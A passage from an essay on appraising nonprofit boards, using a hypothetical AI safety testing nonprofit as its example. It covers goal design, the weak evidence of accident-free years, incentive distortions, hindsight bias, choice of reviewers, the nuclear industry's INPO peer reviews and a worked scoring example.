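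That ranking makes sense for a charity that feeds people, because it can find out within a year whether they are less hungry. A safety organisation can also use outcome goals when the outcome happens often and someone else can confirm it, as with the developers' repairs. But it cares most that no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe may never happen whatever the organisation does, and if one does, the organisation's work will be only one influence among many.

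Output goals, such as a number of tests to run, suit routine work that must come first, since nobody can act on test results until the tests have been run. Their weakness is that useless tests count as much as good ones. One way to check the quality of the testing is for an outsider to give the testers a model that the outsider knows has a dangerous ability, and see whether they find that ability.

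For rare or irreversible harms, decision-quality goals are usually the best choice, because waiting for the result could mean waiting until the harm has happened. These goals take more effort to score. Directors can also produce paperwork to justify a decision they have already made, so a reviewer should check when the paper was written and whether such papers have ever changed the board's mind.

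### Three clean years

A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, though safety organisations and their boards are often tempted to cite one. Suppose one organisation has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 6% chance, and that each year is independent of the last. The chance of three years without a serious accident is 0.98³, or about 94%, for the first and 0.94³, or about 83%, for the second. Three clean years are therefore only about 1.13 times as likely at the safer organisation, even though its yearly risk is a third of the other's.

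Someone who had no idea which of the two they were looking at, and so gave each an even chance, should move to about 53% for the safer one after seeing the record. More years help slowly:

| Years without an accident | Chance at 2% a year | Chance at 6% a year | Factor in favour of the safer organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 83% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 55% | 16% | 3.5 |

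It would take about 55 clean years to favour the safer organisation by ten to one, and few directors serve that long.

An accident is better evidence about an organisation's safety than a year without one, since it is three times as likely at the more dangerous organisation. But the safer organisation still has about a 6% chance of at least one accident in three years, so a single accident doesn't prove that the board was careless.

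Holmstrom (2018), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, discusses a model by James Mirrlees in which a terrible result is far stronger evidence of fault. A worker's output equals effort plus bell-shaped random noise, so the further output falls below normal, the more certain an employer can be that the worker slacked, with no upper limit. Holmstrom calls the example extremely unrealistic. For the two organisations above, the factor stays at three however bad the accident is, unless careless organisations also tend to have worse accidents. If the accident is a catastrophe, a verdict on the board also comes too late to prevent it.

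Near misses happen more often than accidents, so a reviewer can learn more from them. Suppose both organisations have twenty near misses for every accident. The safer one then has a 30% chance of going three years without a near miss, and the more dangerous one has a 3% chance, so a clean record is about eleven times as likely at the safer organisation. But an organisation that never looks for near misses will also record none. Reducing reported near misses would be a bad goal, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting. A goal for how quickly someone acts on each report is safer.

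### Warnings, tests and decisions

A lawsuit over contaminated ice cream shows what a reviewer could check before a disaster. After three customers of the American company Blue Bell died in a listeria outbreak, a shareholder sued the directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to the law firm Troutman, the plaintiff alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process requiring management to keep it informed about food safety, no schedule for considering the subject, and no record of regular discussion of it in the minutes. Mondaq, a legal news site, adds the allegation that increasingly serious deficiencies had come to light before the outbreak, with no record that the board ever discussed them.

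A lower court dismissed the complaint. According to an account on JD Supra, management had regularly reported to the directors on general operations, and the lower court thought the allegations showed at most that this reporting worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2019, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system of oversight and monitor it. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true without finding that they were.

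An outsider with the board's calendar and minutes could have checked for each of those alleged failings before anyone fell ill. They are easy to turn into goals for a board: to have a committee, require reports on the main danger, discuss them on a fixed schedule and record the discussion. An appraisal can also demand more than the court did. A good-faith effort may be enough to avoid liability, but a funder would want to know whether the reports arrived in time and whether the directors acted on them.

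For the testing nonprofit, a reviewer could pick warnings from the staff's list and follow each one to the board's answer. They could compare the tests the organisation planned with those it ran, noting any it dropped shortly before a deadline. For major decisions, they could read the information the directors had and the reasons the directors gave. Charities Services already advises boards to record key decisions in the minutes, with the reasons and the follow-up.

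A board could do all of this well and still suffer a disaster, or be careless and avoid one by luck. But an organisation may handle dozens of warnings and decisions in three years, and these give a reviewer far more evidence than the absence of a disaster over the same period.

### How goals go wrong

The people who set a board's goals usually have to meet them, so they have a reason to aim low. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the goals with the previous year's results. If the board promised to answer 70% of warnings on time when it had just managed 85%, it could meet the goal while doing worse than before. A board that hasn't missed a goal in years may also be setting easy ones, or it may be very good. Figures from comparable organisations help to tell the difference.

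Thresholds can give people a reason to delay results. Holmstrom describes a salesperson who earns a fixed bonus for passing a monthly target. Near the end of the month, she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next one if she is far short of the target or has already passed it. Paying her the same amount for every sale removes the reason to do this. An appraisal can similarly report how close the organisation came as well as whether it passed, so that moving from 91% to 97% still earns some credit. A limit that marks real danger, like the capability thresholds that some AI developers publish, should stay pass or fail.

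The harder problem is that goals can draw effort away from work that nobody measures. Suppose the nonprofit's testers have 200 working days a year in total. A standard test takes 5 days and ends in a report that anyone can count. Investigating a strange result takes 10 days and often ends with nothing to show the board. The organisation would do best with 30 tests and five investigations, which together use all 200 days. But if the board gives the chief executive a bonus for each test, the chief executive loses two bonuses for every investigation. The investigations stop, the number of tests rises to 40, and the board mistakes this for an improvement.

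Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the general theory that a reward both makes people work harder and affects how they divide their attention among their duties. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the exam. The paper shows that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the reward should be for other duties that compete for the same time. In the extreme case, a fixed salary is best, even when part of the job is easy to measure. That result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, which seems a safe assumption at most nonprofits.

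Before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, which Holmstrom thinks was probably one of several causes of the spill. Successful exploration is easy to see, while a slightly late repair to a backup system looks almost harmless. He also cites Wells Fargo, which measured branch managers' performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The fake accounts made the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties.

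The board of the testing nonprofit could reward investigations directly, using whatever rough measure it can find. It could halve the bonus per test, which would also halve the bonus the chief executive loses by investigating instead of running more tests. Or it could split the work, so that one team runs standard tests against a target and another investigates odd results on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour this kind of split, with measurable tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Under some simplifying assumptions, they also find that each task should have exactly one person responsible for it, which is a good reason to name one owner for each goal.

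A reviewer can look for neglect by asking staff what they postponed to hit the target. If the measured figure has risen while the list of overdue repairs or unexplained results has grown, the target is probably doing harm. Unpaid directors have no bonus to chase, but they may still care a lot about a published score. An appraisal's designers need to think more carefully about what it leaves out when directors have more to lose from a poor result.

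Boards can also edit goals late. In November, a board that has answered 74% of warnings on time may lower its target to 70%, calling that more realistic. Or it may keep the target but start counting an email acknowledging a warning as an answer. A reviewer can spot these edits by their date, their direction, and any new threshold just below the current figure. The reviewer needs a copy of the original goals, saved on the first day where the board can't alter it.

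### Judging after the fact

Reviewers make mistakes because they know how things turned out. One is outcome bias, in which people think better of a decision because it ended well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with the results. Participants knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, yet they rated the same decision more favourably when it succeeded. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the effect again with 692.

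Hindsight bias makes people think an event was more foreseeable than it was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that they don't realise how much seeing the event changed their view. A reviewer who knows that a model helped someone attack a hospital may feel that any sensible director would have foreseen the attack.

The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but the other two failed to replicate his result.

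Writing goals down beforehand may not prevent hindsight bias. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting conference posters how expected their results seemed afterwards. Their answers had essentially no relation to whether they had preregistered (a correlation of −0.01). The presenters were describing how they felt about their own work, so the finding may not carry over to an outsider judging a board, but it is still a reason not to rely on written goals to correct the reader's memory of what was expected.

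Preregistration also has a mixed record in other ways. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies didn't have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. A plan written in advance shows what changed only if someone else checks the finished work against it.

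For boards, the most useful record is probably a short note written at the time of each major decision, giving the directors' estimate of the chance that it would go wrong and the facts they relied on. If they wrote 10%, a reviewer can argue that the facts pointed to 40%, which is a better argument than saying the danger was obvious. If the outcome isn't already well known, one reviewer could also remove it from the file so that another can grade the decision without knowing how it turned out.

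### A grid for grading the board

Boards can already grade themselves on how well they set goals. The four-level grid in circulation among nonprofits comes from McKinsey, and the Canadian Olympic Committee hosts a copy of the long version. In a shorter version, McKinsey calls the second level "fair" instead of "average". Two of its rows deal with the board's own goals:

| Level | Setting goals for the board | Evaluating the board against them |
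|---|---|---|
| Poor | The board has no specific goals | The board makes no evaluation |
| Average | The board draws goals from the strategic plan in an ad hoc way and gives its committees no responsibilities | The board looks informally at its major objectives |
| Good | The board sets goals only in certain areas, such as fundraising | The board evaluates itself formally on major goals but has no way to turn the findings into improvements |
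| Distinctive | The board and its committees have concrete goals with timelines, and the board has worked out what staff support they need | The board evaluates itself against the goals and uses the lessons in its plans for improvement |

The descriptions are a good starting point because an outsider can ask for proof of most of them, such as a committee's written goals with dates. Even for an "average" grade, McKinsey requires the chief executive to be evaluated every year against criteria agreed beforehand. The boards in the Stanford survey that set no targets for their executive director might struggle to earn that grade. McKinsey also tells people who don't know an answer to write "D/K" in the comments, which is better than awarding points for a "don't know" answer.

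McKinsey's grid grades how a board handles its goals, so a board that missed every goal but drew thoughtful lessons could rate itself "distinctive", as could a board that set very easy goals. McKinsey doesn't ask for evidence or a threshold fixed in advance, and directors and staff usually fill in the form themselves. It does describe the scoring as taking a "temperature" to start a discussion, and says that few institutions need to be distinctive at everything. A funder using the grid for an appraisal would have to add requirements for evidence and preset thresholds, and have someone other than directors or staff do the grading.

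### Changing a goal honestly

Some people will reasonably object that a mission like reducing risk from AI needs judgement, and that nobody knows enough to fix goals for two years. A test that was difficult when the board chose it may be trivial a year later. Or suppose the nonprofit has a list of five developers whose models it will test, and in March an unknown sixth developer releases a more dangerous model than any of theirs. The staff should test it even if they have to drop something else, but rigid scoring would count the dropped work as a failure.

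The answer is to let the board change the goal and make it show its reasons. British listed companies already work this way when they depart from the corporate code and explain why. For the testing nonprofit, the rules could be short:

- The log keeps the old wording beside the new, with the date, the reason and the latest result known on that date.
- A change in the last quarter of the period takes effect in the next period, unless the original goal has become impossible, illegal or harmful.
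- The board tells the outside reviewer about a change to its own goals within a week.
- The reviewer reports the result against the original goal as well as the amended one, and counts an abandoned goal as withdrawn.

In the example, the log for March would record that the staff had found a more dangerous model and that the board had replaced routine tests of two older models with tests of the new one. A reviewer could see at once that this was sensible. The reviewer could also see if the log instead held five changes that each made a goal easier after a disappointing result.

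A log doesn't help with important work that no goal covered. The reviewer should be free to write about that work too, as long as readers can tell which parts of the report measure the board against its promises and which are the reviewer's opinion. Otherwise, a board that missed its goals could ask a friendly reviewer to dwell on everything else it did that year.

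## Choosing the reviewers

A board can write excellent goals, miss most of them and still get a kind report if it picks the right reviewer. The job could go to consultants, leaders of comparable organisations, former board members, funders, or a permanent evaluation office like the one that examines the International Monetary Fund's work. Ideally, a reviewer would know the organisation well, owe nothing to the people under review, feel free to write something unpleasant, and cost little. None of these groups does well on all four tests:

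| | Knowledge of the organisation | Independence from the board | Freedom to be blunt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | Know boards in general but start from scratch on this one | Weak if the board hires them and may hire them again | Limited by the hope of more work | High fees |
| Peers | Know the work but not the people | Good, unless they share a funder or want a favour | Limited if these directors may review them next | Low fees, but many days of senior people's time |
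| Former members | Know the files, people and decisions up to the day they left | Mixed, because of friendships, grudges and their own past votes | High, unless a contract silences them | Low |
| Funders | Know the plans and accounts, but seldom the boardroom | Don't depend on the board, but have their own grant to defend | High, though directors and staff may not be frank with them | Low for the organisation |
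| Permanent evaluation office | Grows with each review | Good if the board can't choose its head or cut its budget | High if its staff have secure jobs | High to set up, lower once many organisations share it |

A consultant who has seen many boards can tell an ordinary quarrel from a serious one. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland publishes a voluntary code for consultants who review listed companies, the *Code of Practice for board reviewers* (2023), and a nonprofit version (2024). Neither sets minimum qualifications. A consultant who knows nothing about AI could count the days the testing nonprofit's board took to answer a warning, but probably couldn't tell whether the answer made sense.

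Aaron Hurst's proposal in the Stanford Social Innovation Review is attractive because peers could judge a board's work. But in a field with a dozen organisations, a reviewer may be reviewed by the same board the next year, which gives each a reason to be lenient. They may also compete for the same grants, which gives them a reason to be harsh.

A funder that has renewed a grant three times would have to admit its own mistake to criticise the board. Funders may do better to appoint and pay reviewers than to review the board themselves.

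### Former members

Suppose the testing nonprofit's minutes for March 2025 record that the directors "noted" a warning about a new model. A consultant reading them learns almost nothing about the discussion. Someone who attended the meeting may remember that the discussion lasted four minutes, that one director asked for more tests, and that the chair moved on because the office lease was next on the agenda. That memory may be wrong, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask for the director's emails.

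Former members also know which documents exist, so a board can't easily leave out an awkward one. Those who helped write the goals know what the board meant by them. If the board agreed then that acknowledging a warning doesn't count as answering it, it will have trouble persuading them otherwise later.

Former board members no longer have seats that depend on the board's approval. But in a small field they may still want a grant, a job or a reference from someone on the board, so a reviewer's current ties matter as much as when the reviewer left.

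The first objection to using former directors as reviewers is that they may be friends with the current ones. The directors of a self-perpetuating board choose their own colleagues and may have worked with them for years. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland accepts that some familiarity helps a reviewer to follow an organisation's progress, but usually advises reviewers against working with one nonprofit client for more than eight years, or with one listed company for more than six. If several years of occasional visits can bring a consultant too close to a board, several years of membership surely can. The FRC expects companies to explain why they still call a director independent after nine years' service, so calling a director who retired after ten years an independent reviewer would need an explanation too.

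Reviewers with a grievance pose the opposite problem. Debra Turner, who lost her seat on the Conrad Prebys Foundation's board after suing her four colleagues, would know more about the disputed settlement than any consultant. Her findings might be correct, but the other directors would dismiss them and many readers would hesitate to accept them. A call for volunteers would probably disproportionately attract people who have a grudge or want to protect a friend, and a board that chose its own reviewers would pick its friends.

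Some former members can't speak freely, perhaps because they signed a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticising the organisation. The board can waive these terms for the review, and should do so before anyone picks a reviewer. The waiver should cover every former member, since a board that releases only the people it likes controls what the reviewers hear. The waiver can't lift duties owed to other people, such as the duty to protect an employee's privacy. The FRC lists the use of non-disclosure agreements and exit interviews among the sources boards can use to understand a company's culture. A reviewer could therefore ask how many departing directors and staff signed such agreements, even if the signatories can't talk.

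The hardest problem is that former members may have to judge their own decisions, and the obvious remedies lose much of the knowledge that makes them useful. If an appraisal starts in January 2027 and covers the previous three years, a director who left at the end of 2023 took no part in the decisions under review, but also never saw the papers for them. A director who left at the end of 2025 knows the first two years well, but voted on nearly everything in them. If she stands aside from those decisions, she can score only the ones from 2026, which she knows no better than anyone else.

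A former member can still give evidence on the earlier decisions, as long as other people score them. The university reviews that Hurst described divide the work similarly, with alumni on the internal panel only. Former members are probably more valuable as witnesses than as judges, but having one on the panel is useful because she can suggest follow-up questions and notice when a director avoids a question.

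Five rules would deal with most of the risks:

- A former member leaves at least a year before the appraisal starts, so that tempers can cool.
- She scores no decision she took part in, including any vote she lost, because someone who lost a vote may want the result to prove her right.
- Former members hold a minority of the seats and never chair the panel.
- The report discloses how she left (by resignation, removal or the end of a term), any agreement she signed and any current ties to the board.
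- An outside body chooses her from everyone eligible, by lot if several are willing.

Requiring former directors to wait a year before reviewing the board is a compromise. A longer wait would weaken old loyalties, but the reviewer would know less about the period under review. The rule also depends on having enough former directors to choose from. If a board has seven directors who each serve six years, a little over one leaves each year. If they are eligible from one to five years after leaving, four or five people will qualify at any time. A five-person board whose members stay for twelve years would have fewer than two on average, and one of them may be related to the founder.

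### Who appoints and who pays

The FRC advises the chair of a listed company to find out what each reviewer would offer, because methods and costs vary greatly. The chair should watch for existing commercial relationships and other conflicts of interest, and choose someone who can judge independently. The chair should agree the scope with the reviewer and then tell the board. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland wants the terms in writing before the review begins, and tells reviewers to decline the job if they can't agree a scope that allows a fair assessment.

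This is sensible advice, but the chair is one of the people under review. Any serious report will have among its main subjects how the chair runs meetings, handles disagreement and deals with the chief executive. The FRC partly addresses this by allowing the senior independent director, an outside director with special responsibilities, to lead the review of the chair and sometimes the whole process. But that director is also under review and is still judging colleagues.

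The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland warns that clients have limited reviewers' access to individual board members and asked reviewers to change their findings. It advises a reviewer in this position to raise the matter with a contact agreed beforehand and, if that fails, to be willing to withdraw. The contact is normally a board member, and under a British governance code for sports bodies it is the chair, so a reviewer may have to complain about the chair to the chair. A reviewer who withdraws may lose part of the fee, and the board can look for someone more agreeable. The terms of engagement should therefore require a reviewer who withdraws to tell the outside body why.

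Reviewers who sell other services have a further reason to please the client. A firm that charges $30,000 to review a board and $150,000 to recruit a chief executive might write a gentle report in the hope of winning the larger contract, or it might find that the organisation urgently needs a new chief executive. The institute asks reviewers to publish what else they sell and how they handle conflicts, but it doesn't forbid them to sell other services to a client whose board they review. Neither edition of its code includes a measure of how much these sales affect reviewers' findings. A simple safeguard would be to bar the reviewer from selling anything else to the organisation for two years before and after the review.

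Accreditation deals mainly with competence. According to Deloitte (2019), the work on a reviewers' code followed complaints from some respondents to a government consultation that the thoroughness of board evaluations varied significantly. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland chose to make reviewers more open about their methods instead of imposing minimum standards, and it now keeps a directory of accredited reviewers. Its *Board Performance Review Accreditation* lists the requirements for individual applicants, which include a statement of character and standing. Being listed may reassure clients, but it doesn't show that accredited reviewers find more problems. Someone could test that cheaply by planting ten faults in a set of board papers, giving them to accredited and unaccredited reviewers, and counting how many each group finds. The test wouldn't show whether a reviewer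 who noticed a fault would report it to the chair paying for the review.

It is better for someone outside the board to choose the reviewers and hold the money to pay them. This could be a regulator, a group of funders, or a fund that several organisations share. The organisation could object to a reviewer by naming a specific conflict, but it could not propose its own candidate or end the review early. The fee would be the same whatever the verdict. If 30 organisations each had a $30,000 review every three years, a shared fund would need $300,000 a year, or $10,000 from each.

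Choosing reviewers needs more care when an organisation gets most of its income from one funder. If that funder alone chooses them, they may write what the funder wants to read, for example that its grant was a good idea. The funder could instead pay into the fund and let others choose the reviewers.

### How nuclear operators judge one another

American nuclear power companies pay for their own reviewer, but no company can choose a more lenient one. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets standards above the legal minimum and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

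INPO describes the current scheme in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2026. INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews by teams of roughly 18 to 25 people with smaller visits whose team size varies with the plant's performance. The reviewers study the plant's data, watch crews handle simulated emergencies, and examine management and safety culture as well as equipment. INPO has about 305 permanent staff and expected the industry to lend it some 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

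The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission's older account, reports that about a third of each INPO inspection team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers from other companies who joined for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two weeks of preparation and two at the site.

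INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the company's chief executive the grade in a meeting at the end of the visit. At the time of the oil spill, it also gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room once a year and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for the whole conference, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

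The public doesn't see the grades. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust it to keep what they say private. But if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

Several things make operators take the grades seriously. A serious accident at one plant could damage the whole industry, so each company has a selfish reason to want the others inspected properly. The grades also affect what companies pay the industry's mutual insurer. *Changing Business as Usual* adds that the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO, though none had ever left. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend its membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or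 delay opening them until they had dealt with particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

The grades also seem to hold executives' attention. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its other generating units.

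The scheme's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO arranged more inspections, met the company's managers and wrote to them with growing concern. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. A panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peers had shown that they could be very blunt, but by then more than three years had passed since the first reports, and the plant had shut only when the regulator ordered it to.

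It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over its first three decades, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants and operators were gaining experience. Every operator is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Around 2010, between 80% and 90% of plants received a grade of 1 or 2, but the reports are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the plants were that good or the graders were lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether its dependence on the industry's money compromises it.

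The way INPO collects that money answers part of the criticism. Its dues depend on how many sites and reactors a company has, so a company can't save money or find a friendlier inspector by complaining about a grade of 4. But the companies' chief executives make up most of INPO's board, elect its president and approve its dues. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said the chief executives expect INPO to be demanding. They will probably keep expecting this as long as they fear an accident at another company's plant more than a bad grade at their own.

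Most nonprofit leaders lack that fear. A badly run food bank in Ohio does little harm to one in Oregon, so they have less reason to be strict with each other. INPO also concentrates on plants and the executives who run them. It reviews each company's head office every six years, including its oversight of the plants, but meets the board only when invited or when something has gone badly wrong. Its record is good evidence that peers can judge executives harshly, but weaker evidence that directors would do the same to fellow directors.

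The oil spill commission thought an oil industry version of the nuclear operators' scheme was worth trying, but that it would need changes because oil companies were more varied and more worried about revealing secrets to competitors. It insisted that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, should not run the scheme because it had long opposed stricter safety rules. By the same reasoning, an association that lobbies for charities shouldn't choose the people who review their boards.

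### A mixed panel

INPO gives outsiders more power in accrediting training programmes than in inspecting plants. As Place explained to Gallier, INPO keeps a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training in other fields, along with some whom the NRC nominates. Five of them sit on each accrediting board, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear power companies. The board decides whether to renew a company's six-year accreditation, and it can put a weak programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

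The testing nonprofit could use a similar panel of five to appraise its board:

- an experienced board reviewer, who would chair the panel and sell the organisation nothing else
- two leaders of comparable organisations, if possible from other countries and with different main funders
- one former member of the board, under the five rules above
- a safety inspector from another industry, such as aviation

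An outside body would appoint all five reviewers, and funders would pay for the review but have no seat on the panel. The former member would know which files to request, and the two peers could tell whether the board had responded soundly to warnings. The chair would know how boards usually explain away a missed goal. The inspector would probably have no friends or future employers in the field, and so could more easily ask unwelcome questions.

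A mixed panel should also make fewer mistakes, because its members are less likely to share a bias. Suppose each of the five reviewers scores a goal wrongly 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel will be wrong about 6% of the time. But if three of them come from the same circle and always make the same mistakes, they can outvote the other two, and the panel will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer. Real panels will usually fall in between, since everyone reads the same papers and hears the same interviews.

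The main objection is the cost. Five people spending six days each on the appraisal would need 30 working days in total, which a large charity or a well-funded laboratory could afford every three years. If a very small charity needs an appraisal at all, a funder could appoint one peer to spend two days with the files and telephone two former board members.

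## Carrying out and scoring a review

A full review has seven steps. The reviewers agree on a written mandate, request documents, interview directors, executives and staff, watch a board meeting, score each goal separately, let the people under review check the facts, and write the final report.

Imagine an AI safety nonprofit with 40 staff, including the chief executive, and seven directors who meet four times a year. It publishes methods for testing AI models and hopes that other organisations will use them. An outside fund has appointed two reviewers to judge the board over the three years to December 2026, against four goals that the board set at the start:

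| Goal | Weight | What earns 4 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research used by others | 40% | Four outside organisations use the nonprofit's methods (one point for each) |
| Chief executive reviewed with staff interviews | 25% | A written review every year, drawing on interviews with direct reports and other staff |
| Conflicts of interest handled by rule | 20% | Every director declares their interests each year and leaves the room for any vote that affects them |
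| Reserves | 15% | At least six months' running costs in hand at every quarter-end |

In *Big Trustee Breakfast*, a talk for charity trustees, Kippax (2026) quotes a former charity chief executive who had seen many good charities with poor governance systems and many poor charities with good ones. The weights allow for both cases by giving 40% of the marks for use of the research. A board loses those marks if nobody uses the research, however tidy its paperwork is, but useful research can't earn it the other 60%.

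Each goal gets a score from 0 to 4. The scale needs a zero because on a scale of 1 to 4, a board that did nothing would get 25%. Every score needs a definition. NCVO names the bands on its ten-point scale, including "at risk" for 1–2 and "getting a grip" for 5–6, but two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether such a label fits a board. For the chief executive goal, the board in the example agreed that a written review without staff interviews earns 1. Interviewing the direct reports in at least one year earns 2, interviewing them every year earns 3, and including other staff as well earns 4.

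### The mandate and the documents

The mandate contains the goals, weights and scoring definitions, the period under review, the delivery date and the names of the people who will receive the report. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland also wants it to cover access to people and documents and the treatment of confidential information. Under the institute's *Principles of Good Practice for not-for-profit organisations undergoing board performance reviews* (2024), the organisation shouldn't try to change these terms later without the reviewer's agreement. Without this rule, a board that hears awkward questions in the second week could rule its review of the chief executive out of scope.

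The FRC tells the chairs of listed companies to give an external reviewer full access to board and committee papers. Independent Audit, a firm that reviews boards, reads a year's worth of them to see what the board has been dealing with and to prepare questions for the interviews. One year isn't enough in the example, because the goals cover three. The reviewers ask for:

- the minutes of all twelve board meetings, and the full papers for four of them
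- the conflicts policy, the directors' declarations and their role description, all of which the Good Governance Steering Group (2025) suggests as evidence of sound governance
- every written review of the chief executive
- the accounts at each of the twelve quarter-ends
- a contact at each organisation that supposedly uses the research

The reviewers choose the four meetings themselves, since staff who chose them would be tempted to leave out the worst. The board can black out an employee's medical details or a lawyer's advice in the papers if it lists each deletion with the reason.

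The reviewers can judge the conflict-of-interest goal mostly from documents. According to the minutes, directors declared a conflict before six votes and left the room each time. But the minutes won't show an interest that a director hides, so the reviewers also compare the declarations with the nonprofit's contracts and public company registers. They find no undeclared interests and give the goal a 4.

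### Interviews and questionnaires

Most internal reviews combine questionnaires, in which directors rate themselves and their board, with a private conversation between each director and the chair, according to AB magazine's *Why board evaluations are important*. The FRC warns that even an external review that relies on questionnaires is unlikely to uncover how directors deal with one another, and it treats the reviewer's contact with the board and individual directors as a defining factor in a review's quality. An interviewer can ask about the last time the board challenged management, whereas a director filling in a questionnaire can agree that "the board challenges management" without remembering an example.

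Questionnaires can still help reviewers decide what to ask. Kippax recommends interviewing the board and executives to find out which questions matter now, asking both groups those questions, and using the differences between their answers to start a conversation. For example, if directors strongly agree that staff can bring them bad news and the staff strongly disagree, reviewers can begin with that disagreement.

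The FRC wants reviewers to meet each director individually and to talk to the executive team. It also values the views of auditors, advisers and the workforce. In the example, the reviewers ask each of the seven directors what would lead them to replace the chief executive. Four give different answers, and three say they have never thought about it. None of the goals covers this question, so the reviewers include the finding in the report as their opinion, and it doesn't affect the score.

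The FRC also recommends that directors review one another and the chair. The resulting ratings will probably be too kind. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied performance ratings at an online retailer and found that employees who rated each other gave higher scores on average than people whose ratings went only one way. When all directors rate one another, every rating is mutual. Reviewers should pay more attention to the examples directors give than to the numbers.

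### The usual review of a chief executive

In the format Karnofsky has seen most often, one director interviews the people who report directly to the chief executive, and perhaps a few others. The director combines their comments with information about the organisation's progress, then writes a report on what the chief executive does well and could do better. The organisation often presents the progress information itself, so the chief executive may have helped choose it.

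Karnofsky considers this useful despite its many limitations. The director often lacks key information, and staff are often reluctant to be frank with a director even when promised anonymity. Their reluctance is reasonable, because if one of six direct reports criticises how the chief executive handled the budget, she will probably guess that it was the head of finance. Staff also cannot know how close the director is to her.

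The board in the example did less than this. Each year the chair took the chief executive to lunch, then wrote two pages based on the chief executive's own account of her work. People's views of their own performance are a poor guide to what others think of it. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which combined 115 samples covering 37,752 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own performance and their supervisors' ratings of it. Supervisors make mistakes too, but a board that hears only the chief executive's account has nothing to compare it with.

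None of the six direct reports remembers anyone asking for their opinion, so the reviewers give this goal a 1. They don't write a replacement review, because judging the chief executive is still the board's job.

### Getting staff to speak openly

Suppose that five of the 33 employees in the nonprofit's more junior roles know that the chief executive has been hiding failed experiments from the board. If the reviewers interview 12 of the 33 at random, they have about a 9% chance of missing all five. But people who know about a problem don't always mention it. If each of the five would speak up half the time when interviewed, independently of the others, the chance of hearing nothing rises to about 36%. If the reviewers interview all 33, it falls to about 3%.

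At an organisation of 40 people, the reviewers should interview everyone. Half-hour interviews would take 20 hours in total, which two people can manage in a week. Interviewing everyone also protects people who want to raise concerns, because they don't have to ask for a meeting.

The best evidence on candour comes from a very different workplace, a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two of its plants, asking whether the workers' direct supervisors had threatened or harassed them. When interviewers asked in the ordinary way, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment.

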